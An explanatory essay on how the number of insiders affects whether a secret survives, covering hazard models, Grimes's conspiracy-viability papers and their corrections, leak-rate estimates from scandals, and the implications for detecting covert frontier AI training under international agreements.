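# How the number of insiders affects whether an organization can keep a secret

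## Insiders, leaks and exposure

Every insider is someone who could reveal an organization's secret, but a secret known to many people can last longer than one known to a few. Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests for years while many of its employees knew. The writer Clifford Irving's fake autobiography of the billionaire Howard Hughes was exposed within two months of its announcement in December 1971, though only a handful of people knew it was a forgery. These cases leave open how much the number of insiders matters.

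Part of the trouble is that "people who know" is a vague category. Take an invented firm of 200 employees that makes smoke alarms. Its newest alarm fails the safety test, and the managers sell it anyway with forged results. Seventy employees work on the alarm, including those who solder, box, test and deliver it and those who write its paperwork. They are *participants*, people whose work serves the secret project, whether or not they know its purpose. Most of them think the alarm works, but nine know the results are forged: two managers, four test engineers and three clerks who type up the false figures. Three other employees have found out without working on the alarm: the firm's lawyer, an accountant who asked about an odd payment, and an engineer from another product line who heard about it over lunch. These twelve are the *insiders*, participants or colleagues who know enough to reveal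 the secret to an outsider.

The firm has 200 employees, 70 participants and 12 insiders, and an estimate of how likely the secret is to get out should start from the 12 insiders. The gap between the number of employees and the number of insiders can be far wider. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and most of them did not know they were working on a bomb.

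A *leak* is a disclosure, deliberate or accidental, from an insider to someone outside the circle. Suppose one of the test engineers tells her husband about the alarms, and he tells no one. Then one of the clerks writes to the safety regulator, where an official files the letter with forty other complaints and takes no action. Both disclosures are leaks, but the firm is still selling the alarms. *Exposure* comes only when an authority or the public accepts that the secret activity exists and can act on it, for instance when the regulator tests a dozen alarms and orders a recall. Nobody knows how many leaks end with a confidant like the husband. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) answers the familiar argument that "someone would have talked" by suggesting that perhaps someone did, to a lover or a relative, and the story went no further.

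The firm could also be exposed by *outside detection*, which is discovery by measurement, audit or inspection that does not depend on an insider talking. For example, a consumer magazine might hold the alarm over a smoking pan and find that it doesn't sound. Irving's forgery was exposed in roughly this way. Hughes disowned the book by telephone, and Swiss investigators traced the publisher's cheques to an account that Irving's wife had opened. The forgery's quick exposure is therefore poor evidence about how well small groups keep secrets.

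### Hazard and survival

Comparing a secret that lasted two months with one that lasted ten years requires a rate. The *hazard rate* is the rate per year at which a secret that has survived so far comes out. The *survival probability*, written S(t), is the chance that the secret has not come out by time t. If the hazard stays constant, the two are related by

S(t) = exp(−hazard × t).

If the smoke-alarm firm has a hazard of 0.1 per year, its secret has a 90% chance of lasting one year, a 61% chance of lasting five, a 50% chance of lasting about seven and a 37% chance of lasting ten. Doubling the hazard squares the survival probability, so at 0.2 per year the chance of lasting five years drops from 61% to 37%.

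Assuming a constant hazard simplifies the calculation, but it implies that a nine-year-old secret is exactly as likely to come out next year as a new one. A real hazard might rise suddenly when the firm fires one of the clerks, and fall as the people who remember the forged tests retire. If the hazard varies, the sum of the hazard over the years replaces hazard × t.

How long a secret lasts also depends on whether we measure to the first leak or to exposure. As the example of the engineer's husband shows, a leak doesn't always expose the secret immediately. Hagen points out that David Grimes's mathematical model of conspiracies, the best-known attempt to quantify the problem, assumes that it does. Exposure matters more to anyone trying to enforce a rule, and each route to exposure has its own hazard. If leaks would expose the alarm firm at a rate of 0.1 per year and magazine tests would do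 so at another 0.1, and the two routes are independent, the hazards add up to 0.2 per year.

Small chances of detection can accumulate quickly this way. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for detecting AI training from outside by checking a data centre's electricity use, one 300-second window at a time. A single window may not be enough to tell, but even the training runs that were hardest to detect in the study set off the test at several times its 1% false-alarm rate, so the test catches them too with enough observation time.

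An outsider can also use the survival probability to judge how strongly silence suggests that a firm is honest. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the alarm firm is cheating, and no one exposes it for five years. With a hazard of 0.1 per year, a cheating firm would stay unexposed for that long 61% of the time, and an honest firm always would (leaving false accusations aside). The regulator's estimate should therefore fall from 50% to about 38%. Silence is strong evidence of honesty only when the hazard is high or the wait is long.

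### Machiavelli's warning

People have believed for at least five centuries that large plots get exposed. Niccolò Machiavelli devoted a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (book III, chapter 6) to conspiracies, mostly against princes, and observed that men plan many but carry out few. He thought plots came to light either through disclosure, whether treacherous or careless, or through conjecture. He wrote that no plotter can guard against these dangers once "more than three or four persons are privy to" the plot.

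He reasoned that a plotter may find one or two people who would die for him, but not many, and that men tend to overrate how much others love them. By this reasoning, if a plotter recruits the most reliable people first, each newcomer is a somewhat worse risk than the last, so the danger grows faster than the number of plotters.

Machiavelli used "conjecture" to mean something close to outside detection. In Piso's plot against Nero, a conspirator named Scaevinus made his will, freed his slaves, and told his freedman to sharpen a rusty dagger and prepare bandages. The freedman inferred that there was a plot and went to Nero. Nero's men then seized Scaevinus and a second conspirator, and the two gave different accounts of a conversation between them. Machiavelli drew the general rule that no two people can agree perfectly in a false account. Inspectors rely on the same principle when they interview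 employees separately.

He also knew of counterexamples. More than fifty people were in on the Pazzi conspiracy against Lorenzo and Giuliano de' Medici, and it stayed secret until the conspirators struck. Plautianus, who plotted against the emperor Severus, entrusted the killing to a single tribune, who denounced him.

Machiavelli's figure of three or four does not carry over well to a modern firm or ministry. His informer went to the most powerful man in the country and could expect his gratitude, whereas an employee who reports on an employer, or an official who reports on a government, is usually reporting on the more powerful party. Machiavelli's sample would also have left out plots that their members dropped and never mentioned again. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, makes the same objection to modern versions of the claim: nobody can list the secrets that people are still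 keeping, so nobody knows what share of all secrets has come out. Such claims still appear, as when AI Frontiers, discussing how to protect a government AI project from spies, calls insiders the leakiest part of any security project.

### Covert frontier training

Machiavelli wrote to warn princes, and people now ask his question about AI for a similar reason. *Covert frontier training* means training a highly capable AI model in secret, in breach of a law or an international agreement. No international agreement limits training today, though China and the United States agreed in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by those two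 countries that would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. (The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that.) Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more computing capacity than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, as its drafters say.

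They want the treaty because they think AI far more capable than humans could end in human extinction. Even someone who doubts that can see why such a treaty would need a way to catch cheats. A state that holds back while its rival trains AI in secret gives up its position and may get no safety in return. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may therefore refuse to limit themselves at all unless they can check on each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, arguing that checking could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

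The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has sketched a deal in which the US and China trace all existing AI chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of them. The group calculates that a state training dangerous AI in a hidden project on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the group does not want the deal to last too long. These estimates are tentative, since the group says in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

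Physical detection, such as satellite imagery and power monitoring, can find hidden data centres without an insider. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes it from information gathering, which draws on records, whistleblowers and human intelligence. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, which weakens information gathering as well.

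Verifiers could start soonest with *personnel-based verification*, which checks compliance with an agreement through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence on people. Baker and colleagues note that it needs no new hardware and so might be ready at short notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) sorts the ways of finding covert projects by priority and puts whistleblowers at the top.

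### The argument in five premises

Behind that confidence in people lies an argument which its users seldom spell out. It has five premises:

1. Covert frontier training needs many insiders.
2. Each additional insider adds to the risk of a leak.
3. The risk per person is high enough to matter within the project's life.
4. A leak leads to exposure in time for others to act.
5. The organizers cannot divide knowledge finely enough to prevent this.

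If all five hold, a covert project will probably be exposed before it has done what its sponsors wanted. Each is plausible, but not obviously true.

The evidence that a violation would have many insiders mostly shows that it would have many participants, some of whom may not know enough to expose it. Baker and colleagues say that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people. For a hidden data centre, they list officials, researchers, builders, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and finance clerks among those who would have some information. An electrician in that building may not know what the machines compute, so whether he counts as an insider depends on what the rules forbid. If they forbid only certain training runs, he knows little of use. Under a rule like the 16-chip limit, the unmonitored chips are themselves the violation, and an electrician who can say what is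 in the racks can expose it. Those who write the rules therefore have some control over how many insiders a violation creates. They have less control over automation. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force, and each job they take over leaves one fewer person who might talk.

Each insider almost certainly adds some risk, but some may add more than others, and one person's decision to talk may depend on what the others do. The third premise depends as much on how long the project takes as on the insiders' character. For example, if the hazard of exposure is 0.1 per year, a six-month project has a 95% chance of finishing unexposed, while a ten-year project with the same workforce has a 37% chance.

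The fourth premise depends heavily on the words "in time". Hagen, again following Coady, stresses that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so a plot can succeed even if it is later exposed. If a government learns of a forbidden model a year after its rival finished training it, the rival has been exposed, but too late for the government to stop the training. Baker and colleagues list several ways to encourage whistleblowers, but say that a determined state might still overcome these measures with enough compartmentalization and loyalty. They rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear.

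Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at only about 33%. That figure is too crude to take literally, because the premises overlap (dividing knowledge finely is one way of having few insiders) and most of them can be partly true. Even if a premise fails, a covert project may still be caught, because inspectors may find the site without anyone's help. The argument also doesn't need to be nearly as strong for deterrence as for detection, since a government that sees a one-in-three chance of being caught may decide that the project is not worth it.

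## If each insider may leak independently

A simple model can estimate the risk that each insider adds. It assumes that every insider has the same chance of leaking in any one year, called the *per-person leak rate*, or p. It also assumes *independence*, meaning that one insider's decision to talk does not depend on what the others do. Independence keeps the arithmetic easy, but it is at best roughly true, because real insiders gossip and watch what happens to colleagues who speak up.

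Take the twelve insiders at the smoke-alarm firm and suppose that p is 1%. Each of them has a 99% chance of keeping quiet for a year, so the chance that all twelve do is 0.99^12, or about 89%. For the secret to last five years, all twelve must keep quiet in each of the five, and the chance of that is 0.99^60, or about 55%. In general, the chance that N insiders go t years without a leak is

S(t) = (1 − p)^(Nt) ≈ exp(−pNt).

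The approximation is good when p is small. For the alarm firm it gives 54.9% instead of the exact 54.7%. It is the constant-hazard formula again, with pN as the hazard of a first leak. For the firm, that hazard is 0.12 per year.

The expected time to the first leak is 1/(pN), a little over eight years for the firm's 12 insiders. Doubling N halves the expected time, so with 24 insiders it is a little over four years. Doubling N less than doubles the chance of a leak within a fixed period, because that chance can't go above 100%. The firm's chance of a leak within five years rises from 45% to 70%.

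N and t enter the formula only as a product, measured in insider-years. Twelve people keeping a secret for five years run the same risk as sixty people keeping it for one. People who leave the firm continue to add insider-years because they still know the secret. Suppose two of the twelve leave each year and two newcomers learn the secret in their place. After five years, 22 people know it, although only 12 of them work there, and the total is about 85 insider-years instead of 60. The chance of keeping the secret for the five years drops from 55% to 43%.

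The insiders don't need to be equally discreet either. If their leak rates differ, the hazard is roughly the sum of the rates. This allows for Machiavelli's view that a plotter's later recruits are less reliable than the first ones. If the first recruit leaks at 0.1% a year, the second at 0.2% and so on, the hazard is 5.5% a year with ten recruits and 21% with twenty, so doubling the group nearly quadruples the hazard.

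### How long a faked moon landing would stay secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a version of this model to answer people who believe popular conspiracy theories, such as that NASA faked the moon landings or that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer. He assumed for the sake of argument that the conspiracy was real and asked how soon somebody would have given it away.

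He assumed that the conspirators mostly want to keep the secret, that leaks are rare and independent, and that any single leak exposes the whole thing. He left out outside detection, which could only make a conspiracy fail sooner. His formula for the chance L that a conspiracy has failed by time t is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

He estimated p by working backwards from three exposed scandals, which gave values from 4.09×10^-6 to 2.45×10^-4 a year. He used the lowest, to be as generous as possible to the conspirators. He mostly set N to everyone on the payroll. For the moon-landing hoax he used 411,000 people, NASA's peak employment in 1965, and for a suppressed cancer cure he used the staffs of eight large drug companies.

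The table shows how long each conspiracy would take to reach a 95% chance of failure. The last column uses the same p and N with the hazard pN derived above.

| Supposed conspiracy | People | Time according to Grimes (years) | Time with hazard pN (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake moon landings | 411,000 | 3.68 | 1.8 |
| Climate hoax, climate scientists only | 29,083 | 26.77 | 25.2 |
| Climate hoax, with scientific bodies | 405,000 | 3.70 | 1.8 |
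| Vaccine cover-up, US and world health agencies only | 22,000 | 34.78 | 33.3 |
| Vaccine cover-up, with drug companies | 736,000 | 3.15 | 1.0 |
| Hidden cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.17 | 1.0 |

Grimes also calculated how large a conspiracy could be if its chance of failure was to stay below 5%. At his lowest p, the limit is 2,521 people for 5 years (his table has 2,531, apparently a misprint), 1,257 for 10 years, 628 for 20, 251 for 50 and 125 for 100. In every case, the number of people times the number of years comes to about 12,500 insider-years. At his highest p, the limit is only about 210 insider-years, or 42 people for five years.

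From these results he concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". Whether they do depends on how much risk the conspirators will tolerate. At his lowest p, a group of 1,000 reaches a 5% chance of exposure after about twelve and a half years, but it has an even chance of lasting about 170 years, which few conspirators would consider untenable. His conclusion is much stronger for groups of several hundred thousand, if that many people would really have known the secret.

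Hagen sees no obvious reason why more than a few hundred people would have been in a position to reveal a faked moon landing. If that is right, the figure of 411,000 insiders is about a thousand times too high. With 300 insiders and the same yearly chance of a leak per person (p = 4.09×10^-6), the chance of exposure would take more than 2,400 years to reach 95%.

Grimes had foreseen part of this objection. He agreed that only people with adequate knowledge of the deception should count, but argued that in science this means nearly everyone who works with the data, since other scientists would catch a small group of cheats. This is plausible for a fraud that involves a whole field, like a climate hoax, but less plausible for the cancer cure. If a team at Merck found one and its managers hid it, Hagen sees no reason why everyone at Merck would know about it, let alone everyone at Pfizer and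 Novartis.

### Why no large conspiracy fails in under three years

The table's two columns of times nearly agree for the smaller groups but differ by a factor of two or three for the larger ones, because of an error in the formula. Grimes used 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of N people leaks within a year, where he should have used a rate. That chance cannot exceed 1, even when the expected number of leaks per year does. For example, if 411,000 people each leak at a rate of 4.09×10^-6 a year, the expected number of leaks is about 1.7 a year.

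The mix-up makes little difference for small groups. With 5,000 people, the chance of a leak within a year is 2.02% and the rate is 2.05%. For large groups, the formula gives inconsistent results. It uses an 81% chance that at least one of NASA's 411,000 employees leaks within a year to calculate a 56% chance that the hoax has failed by the end of that year, even though any leak is assumed to make the hoax fail.

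The chance of failure reaches 95% when the hazard times the number of years equals ln 20, or about 3.0. If the hazard can never exceed 1 per year, this takes at least 3.0 years, no matter how many people know. Under that cap, even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. The four largest conspiracies in the table come out between 3.15 and 3.70 years mainly because of this minimum.

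A footnote in *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on the Dutch sceptics' site Kloptdatwel, gives the correct formula for a constant group and notes that with hundreds of thousands of conspirators, the secret would come out much sooner than Grimes calculated. Correcting the error therefore strengthens his case against the conspiracy theories, if one accepts his numbers for N and p.

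### Curves that rise and then fall

Some conspiracies need no upkeep after the event itself, so the number of people who know the secret should shrink as they die. Grimes also modelled this, for a group of 5,000 with p at 5×10^-6. If the conspirators are 40 years old on average and die at normal human rates, the chance that the conspiracy has failed rises to 38% after 29 years and then declines. If half the remaining conspirators disappear every ten years, the chance peaks at 12% after 14 years. Grimes explained that the chance declines because fewer people are left to betray the secret.

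This cannot be right. The curve can flatten but not fall, because L is the chance that the secret has come out by a given time, and a secret that came out in year 14 is still out in year 30. Jonathan Jones, posting as nmrqip (2016), pointed this out on the journal's website three days after publication, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. He wrote that, in medical terms, the falling curves describe dead patients who come back to life if you wait long enough.

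Robbins (2017) explains the error in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. When the group shrinks, the hazard has to be added up year by year. The formula instead multiplies the final hazard by the number of years that have passed, as though the group had always been that small. In the scenario where the group halves every ten years, 2,500 conspirators remain after a decade. The published curve shows a 12% chance of failure by then, which is right for a group that had 2,500 members all along. Adding up the hazard year by year gives about 16%, and the correct curve rises further before levelling off at about 30%.

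Grimes replied to Jones within two hours. He agreed that a group whose size changes needs a different kind of model, and noted that the paper's conclusions were based on groups of constant size. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, agreed two days later. He added that the error had made the analysis conservative, because the right method would give shrinking groups a higher chance of failure.

In the thread that nmrqip had opened, Robbins objected that the conclusions had survived only because nobody had tested the faulty part, since every worked example either used a group of constant size or ended too soon for deaths to matter. Without the faulty part, what remains is a standard probability curve and a value of p drawn from three cases whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 50. The economist Richard Tol added that statisticians had published methods in 1972 for handling hazards that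 change over time. Jones asked how the paper had passed peer review when its own figures showed the impossible curves.

Bauch answered that the mathematics didn't have to be new if the application was, and that three estimates of p were better than none. He also told Mother Jones, for *This Chart Shows Why Your Conspiracy Theory Is Really Dumb* (2016), that he did not expect a retraction. He was right that this error does not affect the main results. But Robbins had the stronger argument about what the paper adds, since anyone who assumes that insiders leak independently can write down the curve, and the outcome then depends entirely on the values of p and N.

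The journal published Grimes's *Correction* (2016) in March. It replaces the multiplication by time with an integral,

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds), with s running from 0 to t,

so that all the curves now rise. It also changes one of the reported limits. The paper had put the largest one-off conspiracy that would never pass a 5% chance of failure at about 650 people, and the correction gives 1,328. The new figure is higher only because it covers just the first ten years. A 40-year-old has about 34 years left under the paper's mortality formula, so a limit of 12,500 insider-years allows fewer than 400 people if the secret has to outlive them all.

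The correction does not change the term 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the three-year floor remains. Neither Bauch nor the critics in the thread had mentioned this problem, although the Dutch footnote had described it a month earlier.

### The same formula, counted in weeks

Five years later, Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the model to claims that the pandemic was a hoax, a pretext for mass vaccination or an effect of 5G radio signals. He kept the corrected integral and the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. He again counted whole workforces and used his lowest value of p.

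This time he let the number of conspirators grow. Scientists were publishing on COVID-19 at an accelerating rate, and if the disease were a hoax, they would all have to be involved. He fitted a curve to the number of papers, assumed three new authors for each, and estimated that the number of researchers would pass 300,000 within a year. By his figures, the 52,765 staff of 20 public health bodies would take 171 weeks to reach a 50% chance of exposure, or 50 weeks with the researchers added. The telecoms companies in the 5G theory employ more than two million people and would reach a 50% chance in 5 weeks.

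He also kept the term 1 − (1 − p)^N, but he converted p to a weekly rate, 7.69×10^-8. The floor is now three weeks instead of three years, so it hardly affects the results. This shows that the old floor came from the choice of unit. The 2021 formula gives the moon-landing hoax about 96 weeks, or 1.85 years, to reach a 95% chance of failure. The 2016 formula gave 3.68 years for the same 411,000 people and practically the same p. The result should not depend on the unit of time, and using the hazard pN avoids this problem.

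### Fifty insiders for five years

People who worry about secret projects usually have something much smaller than NASA in mind. Suppose 50 insiders have to keep a secret for five years, or 250 insider-years. At the lowest p that Grimes found, 4.09×10^-6, the chance of a leak is 0.1%, and at his highest, 2.45×10^-4, it is 5.9%. If each insider had a 1% chance of leaking each year, it would be 92%.

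So the same group of 50 is almost certain to keep the secret or almost certain to leak it, depending on p, which nobody has measured well. The chance of a leak rises from 5% to 95% as p rises from about 0.02% to 1.2%, a factor of nearly 60. The highest and lowest of the three published estimates of p differ by about the same factor.

The lowest estimate implies that an insider would leak about once in 245,000 years, which is hard to believe of people who know a damaging secret. Robbins objects that gossip is too common for people to be that discreet. The estimate is so low partly because Grimes divided by the staffs of whole organizations, most of whom had nothing to tell, so his figure is closer to a rate per employee than a rate per insider. Applying it to 50 people who all know the secret will probably make the secret look much safer than it is.

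The formula also gives the value of p that someone must assume to be confident that a project will leak. For 50 insiders to have an even chance of a leak within two years, p has to be ln 2 divided by 100 insider-years, or about 0.7%. That is 28 times the highest of the three estimates and about 1,700 times the lowest. It isn't absurd, since it means that about one insider in 140 talks in a given year, but a person who expects a leak that quickly is implicitly assuming a value like this.

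### When p is uncertain

Picking a middle value for p when it is uncertain makes secrets look more fragile than they are. Suppose an analyst is assessing a suspected project with 50 insiders and doesn't know whether they are seasoned intelligence officers, for whom p is 0.1%, or ordinary engineers, for whom it is 2%. The analyst thinks the two equally likely.

Officers would have an 86% chance of keeping the secret for three years and engineers a 5% chance, which averages to 46%. Applying the average leak rate of 1.05% instead gives a 21% chance, less than half that, but no group in the example has that rate.

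The gap arises because the chance of survival falls more and more slowly as p rises. Once p is high enough for a leak to be nearly certain, raising it further barely lowers that chance, so the engineers' high rate raises the average rate more than it lowers the average chance of survival. For any spread of possible values of p, the chance of survival at the average rate is lower than the average chance of survival, and the difference grows with the analyst's uncertainty.

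This result depends on the analyst being unsure about the whole group at once. In the original example, each insider decides alone, but they all have the same leak rate and the analyst doesn't know what it is. If the analyst instead knew that the project had 25 officers and 25 engineers, the hazard would be the sum of their rates, and the secret would have a 21% chance of lasting three years, the same as if everyone had the average rate.

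The analyst should also become less worried about a leak as time passes without one. At the start, the expected hazard is 0.525 per year. After three years without a leak, the insiders are probably officers, since engineers would most likely have talked by then. The probability that they are officers rises from 50% to 95%, and the expected hazard drops to about 0.1 per year. This is another reason, besides retirements, why an old secret can be less likely to come out next year than a new one, even if the hazard in each project is constant.

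Uncertainty about p also weakens the effect of the number of insiders. At the average rate, going from 50 insiders to 100 would cut the chance that the secret lasts three years from 21% to 4%. When p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, the same change cuts it only from 46% to 37%, because 100 officers would probably still keep the secret and even 50 engineers would probably have leaked it. Doubling N still halves the expected time to a leak for either group, but the outcome depends in large part on which group holds the secret.

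Uncertainty about p affects how much an inspector can learn from silence. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is running the 50-person project, and would hear of any leak. After three years without a leak, the inspector's probability that the project exists falls to 17% using the average rate, but only to 31% when allowing for both possible values of p.

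## How often insiders talk

The evidence on p comes from a few exposed scandals and some research on fraud and price-fixing that tries to account for undetected cases. The best way to measure p would be to follow many secrets from the start, recording how many people knew each one, who talked, and when. Nobody has done this, because people with secrets to protect rarely agree to be studied.

### Three scandals

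Grimes took his values of p from three American scandals. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme the National Security Agency (NSA) used for mass surveillance of internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun of the US Public Health Service exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama without telling them their diagnosis or properly treating them. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI agent, exposed unsound work in the bureau's forensic laboratory. A later review found that at least 26 of the 28 hair analysts there had given misleading testimony.

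To estimate p from a scandal, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. This makes p roughly ln 2 divided by the number of insider-years. His inputs and results were as follows.

| Scandal | People counted | Years | Insider-years | p per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 0.00041% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 0.00042% |
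| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 0.025% |

The FBI figure is sixty times the NSA figure, but this doesn't show that FBI staff were less discreet. Luck affects how soon a secret comes out, so a single exposure is weak evidence of the underlying rate. Even with a perfect count of people and years, the top of a 95% confidence interval for p from a single case would be nearly 150 times the bottom. If three groups had identical leak rates, their highest and lowest estimates would still differ by a factor of sixty or more about 7% of the time.

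The counts of people are rough. The 30,000 is the NSA's total staff, and Grimes himself thought that far fewer knew about PRISM. Snowden was a contractor, so a count of staff may not include him. For Tuskegee, historical figures were hard to find, so the 6,700 is the number of officers in today's Public Health Service, although the study mainly concerned one much smaller division. The 500 is a modern estimate of the FBI's forensic staff. Grimes chose high numbers on purpose because the more people who kept quiet, the lower p must be, and he wanted his estimates to favor the conspirators.

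If only the 28 hair analysts knew about the bad testimony, p in the FBI case rises to 0.41%, about 17 times the published figure. At that rate, 50 insiders would have a 64% chance of a leak within five years, compared with 5.9% at the published rate. Grimes counted more insiders because Whitehurst's disclosures revealed problems across the whole department.

The length of time is also debatable. The FBI laboratory opened in 1932, and counting from then would cut p to about 0.002%. Grimes rejected this because people in the early years probably didn't know the methods were unsound. He counted from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors about the problems. That seems right, but depending on who is counted and from when, this one case can give any value from 0.002% (500 people for 66 years) to 0.41% (28 people for six), a range of nearly 200 to one.

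For Tuskegee, he counted from 1947, arguing that the study became unethical once doctors knew that penicillin cured syphilis. Hagen replies that the doctors deceived the men from the start, in 1932, and that the question is how long people kept the secret, not when keeping it became wrong. Hagen is right. Over the full 40 years, p drops to 0.00026%, which is lower than the NSA value that was supposed to be the most generous available. But the doctors published their findings in medical journals throughout, so it is doubtful that Tuskegee belongs in a sample of secrets at all.

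### The people who talked had not taken part

The philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, whose objection Hagen discusses, points out that none of the three people who talked was a conspirator. Whitehurst reported misconduct he had no part in. Buxtun came across the Tuskegee study through his job and went to the press when his managers ignored him. Snowden, on Dentith's account, was an outsider who discovered what the NSA was doing. If p is supposed to be the chance that a conspirator reveals the conspiracy, these scandals include no examples of a conspirator doing so.

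Hagen gives the best reply on Grimes's behalf, which is that all three worked inside the institutions they exposed. An insider doesn't need to be guilty, so at the smoke-alarm firm, the engineer who heard about the forged tests over lunch can expose them just as well as the clerks who typed them up.

This reply means the leaks still count, but it makes the number of insiders harder to estimate. If innocent colleagues who talk count as insiders, so must those who knew and kept quiet, and nobody knows how many did. Hagen thinks the relevant number is how many people were in a position to find out, but calls it "hopelessly vague and immeasurable".

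Dentith's point also suggests that p may differ from one insider to another. A clerk who typed the false figures might go to prison along with the managers, while an engineer who only heard about them risks just his job. If people like the engineer do most of the talking, a secret with 50 guilty insiders could easily outlast one with 20 guilty insiders and 10 innocent ones. Anyone hoping to hear from insiders should then look especially to those who know but took no part.

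### Secrets that never came out

Counting whole staffs makes the estimate of p too low. The estimate is too high if it is based only on secrets that came out, an error known as *selection bias*. Coady and Hagen's point about secrets that people are still keeping applies here too. A small calculation shows how much leaving those secrets out can distort an estimate.

Suppose a thousand firms start selling faulty smoke alarms in the same year, and each has a 1% hazard of exposure per year. After 20 years, about 181 of them have been exposed, after an average of 9.7 years. An analyst who has only those 181 cases will conclude that such secrets last about ten years and that the hazard is about 10% a year, ten times the true figure. To estimate the hazard correctly, the analyst would also have to count the 20 years that each of the other 819 firms kept its secret. The bias is worst for well-kept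 secrets. If the hazard were 50% a year, almost every firm would be exposed within the 20 years and the error would disappear.

Grimes conceded that using exposed cases might make his p too high. He thought the true value was probably even higher, because his other inputs were generous and even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. Watergate doesn't support his argument, because it is also an exposed case. He may well be right that the inflated head counts matter more than the reliance on exposed cases, but this is a guess, because nobody has measured either error.

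Ross (2022) argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that a bigger collection of scandals would not solve the problem. The conspiracies that stay hidden may punish talkers more harshly or choose more carefully whom to tell, and exposed cases would not reveal this. Ross also doubts that social scientists could measure p by experiment. The subjects would have to resemble people who join conspiracies, and they would have to face ruin if they talked, which no ethics board would approve. He concludes that there is currently no feasible way to estimate p.

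That conclusion is hard to avoid for the conspiracies Ross has in mind, which by definition have never come out. Someone who wants to catch cheats has the slightly easier problem of finding how often secrets come out among all those that people start keeping, including the badly kept ones. It would help if some outside event exposed the secrets of a fair sample of organizations, whether or not anyone inside had talked.

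### What Arthur Andersen's clients were hiding

Something close to this happened in 2001. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of all large public companies in the United States, including the energy company Enron. The Enron scandal broke that autumn, destroying Andersen and putting all its other clients under suspicion. Those clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for similar frauds.

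Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this burst of scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, and counted the frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny uncovered all of it among Andersen's former clients. The chance that a fraud comes to light under normal conditions is then

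(share of other companies with a revealed fraud) ÷ (share of Andersen clients with a revealed fraud).

For frauds that auditors brought to light, their results correspond to 14 of the 2,404 other companies (0.58%) and 7 of the 353 Andersen clients (1.98%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.29. The ratio is 0.34 for companies that had to correct their published accounts, excluding clerical errors. Pooling the two gives their best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two frauds stay hidden for every one that comes to light. They estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

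Dyck and colleagues checked in two ways whether Andersen's clients were simply more prone to fraud than other companies. They compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting in the years before the scandal, and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They then repeated the comparison for frauds discovered between 2004 and 2006, after the scrutiny had faded, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

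The figure of 0.33 for the chance of detection assumes that scrutiny uncovered every fraud among Andersen's clients, which is almost certainly false. By one estimate, a quarter of those clients even kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm. If some frauds stayed hidden, the true chance of detection is lower, so 0.33 is best read as an upper limit. Broader measures of misconduct gave higher ratios, 0.47 and 0.52, but they include offences that a new auditor would be less likely to notice.

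I would not rely heavily on the exact number, because one of the two measures is based on seven Andersen clients and the other counts corrections, which may not involve fraud.

 The broad finding, that most corporate fraud stays hidden, is more secure.

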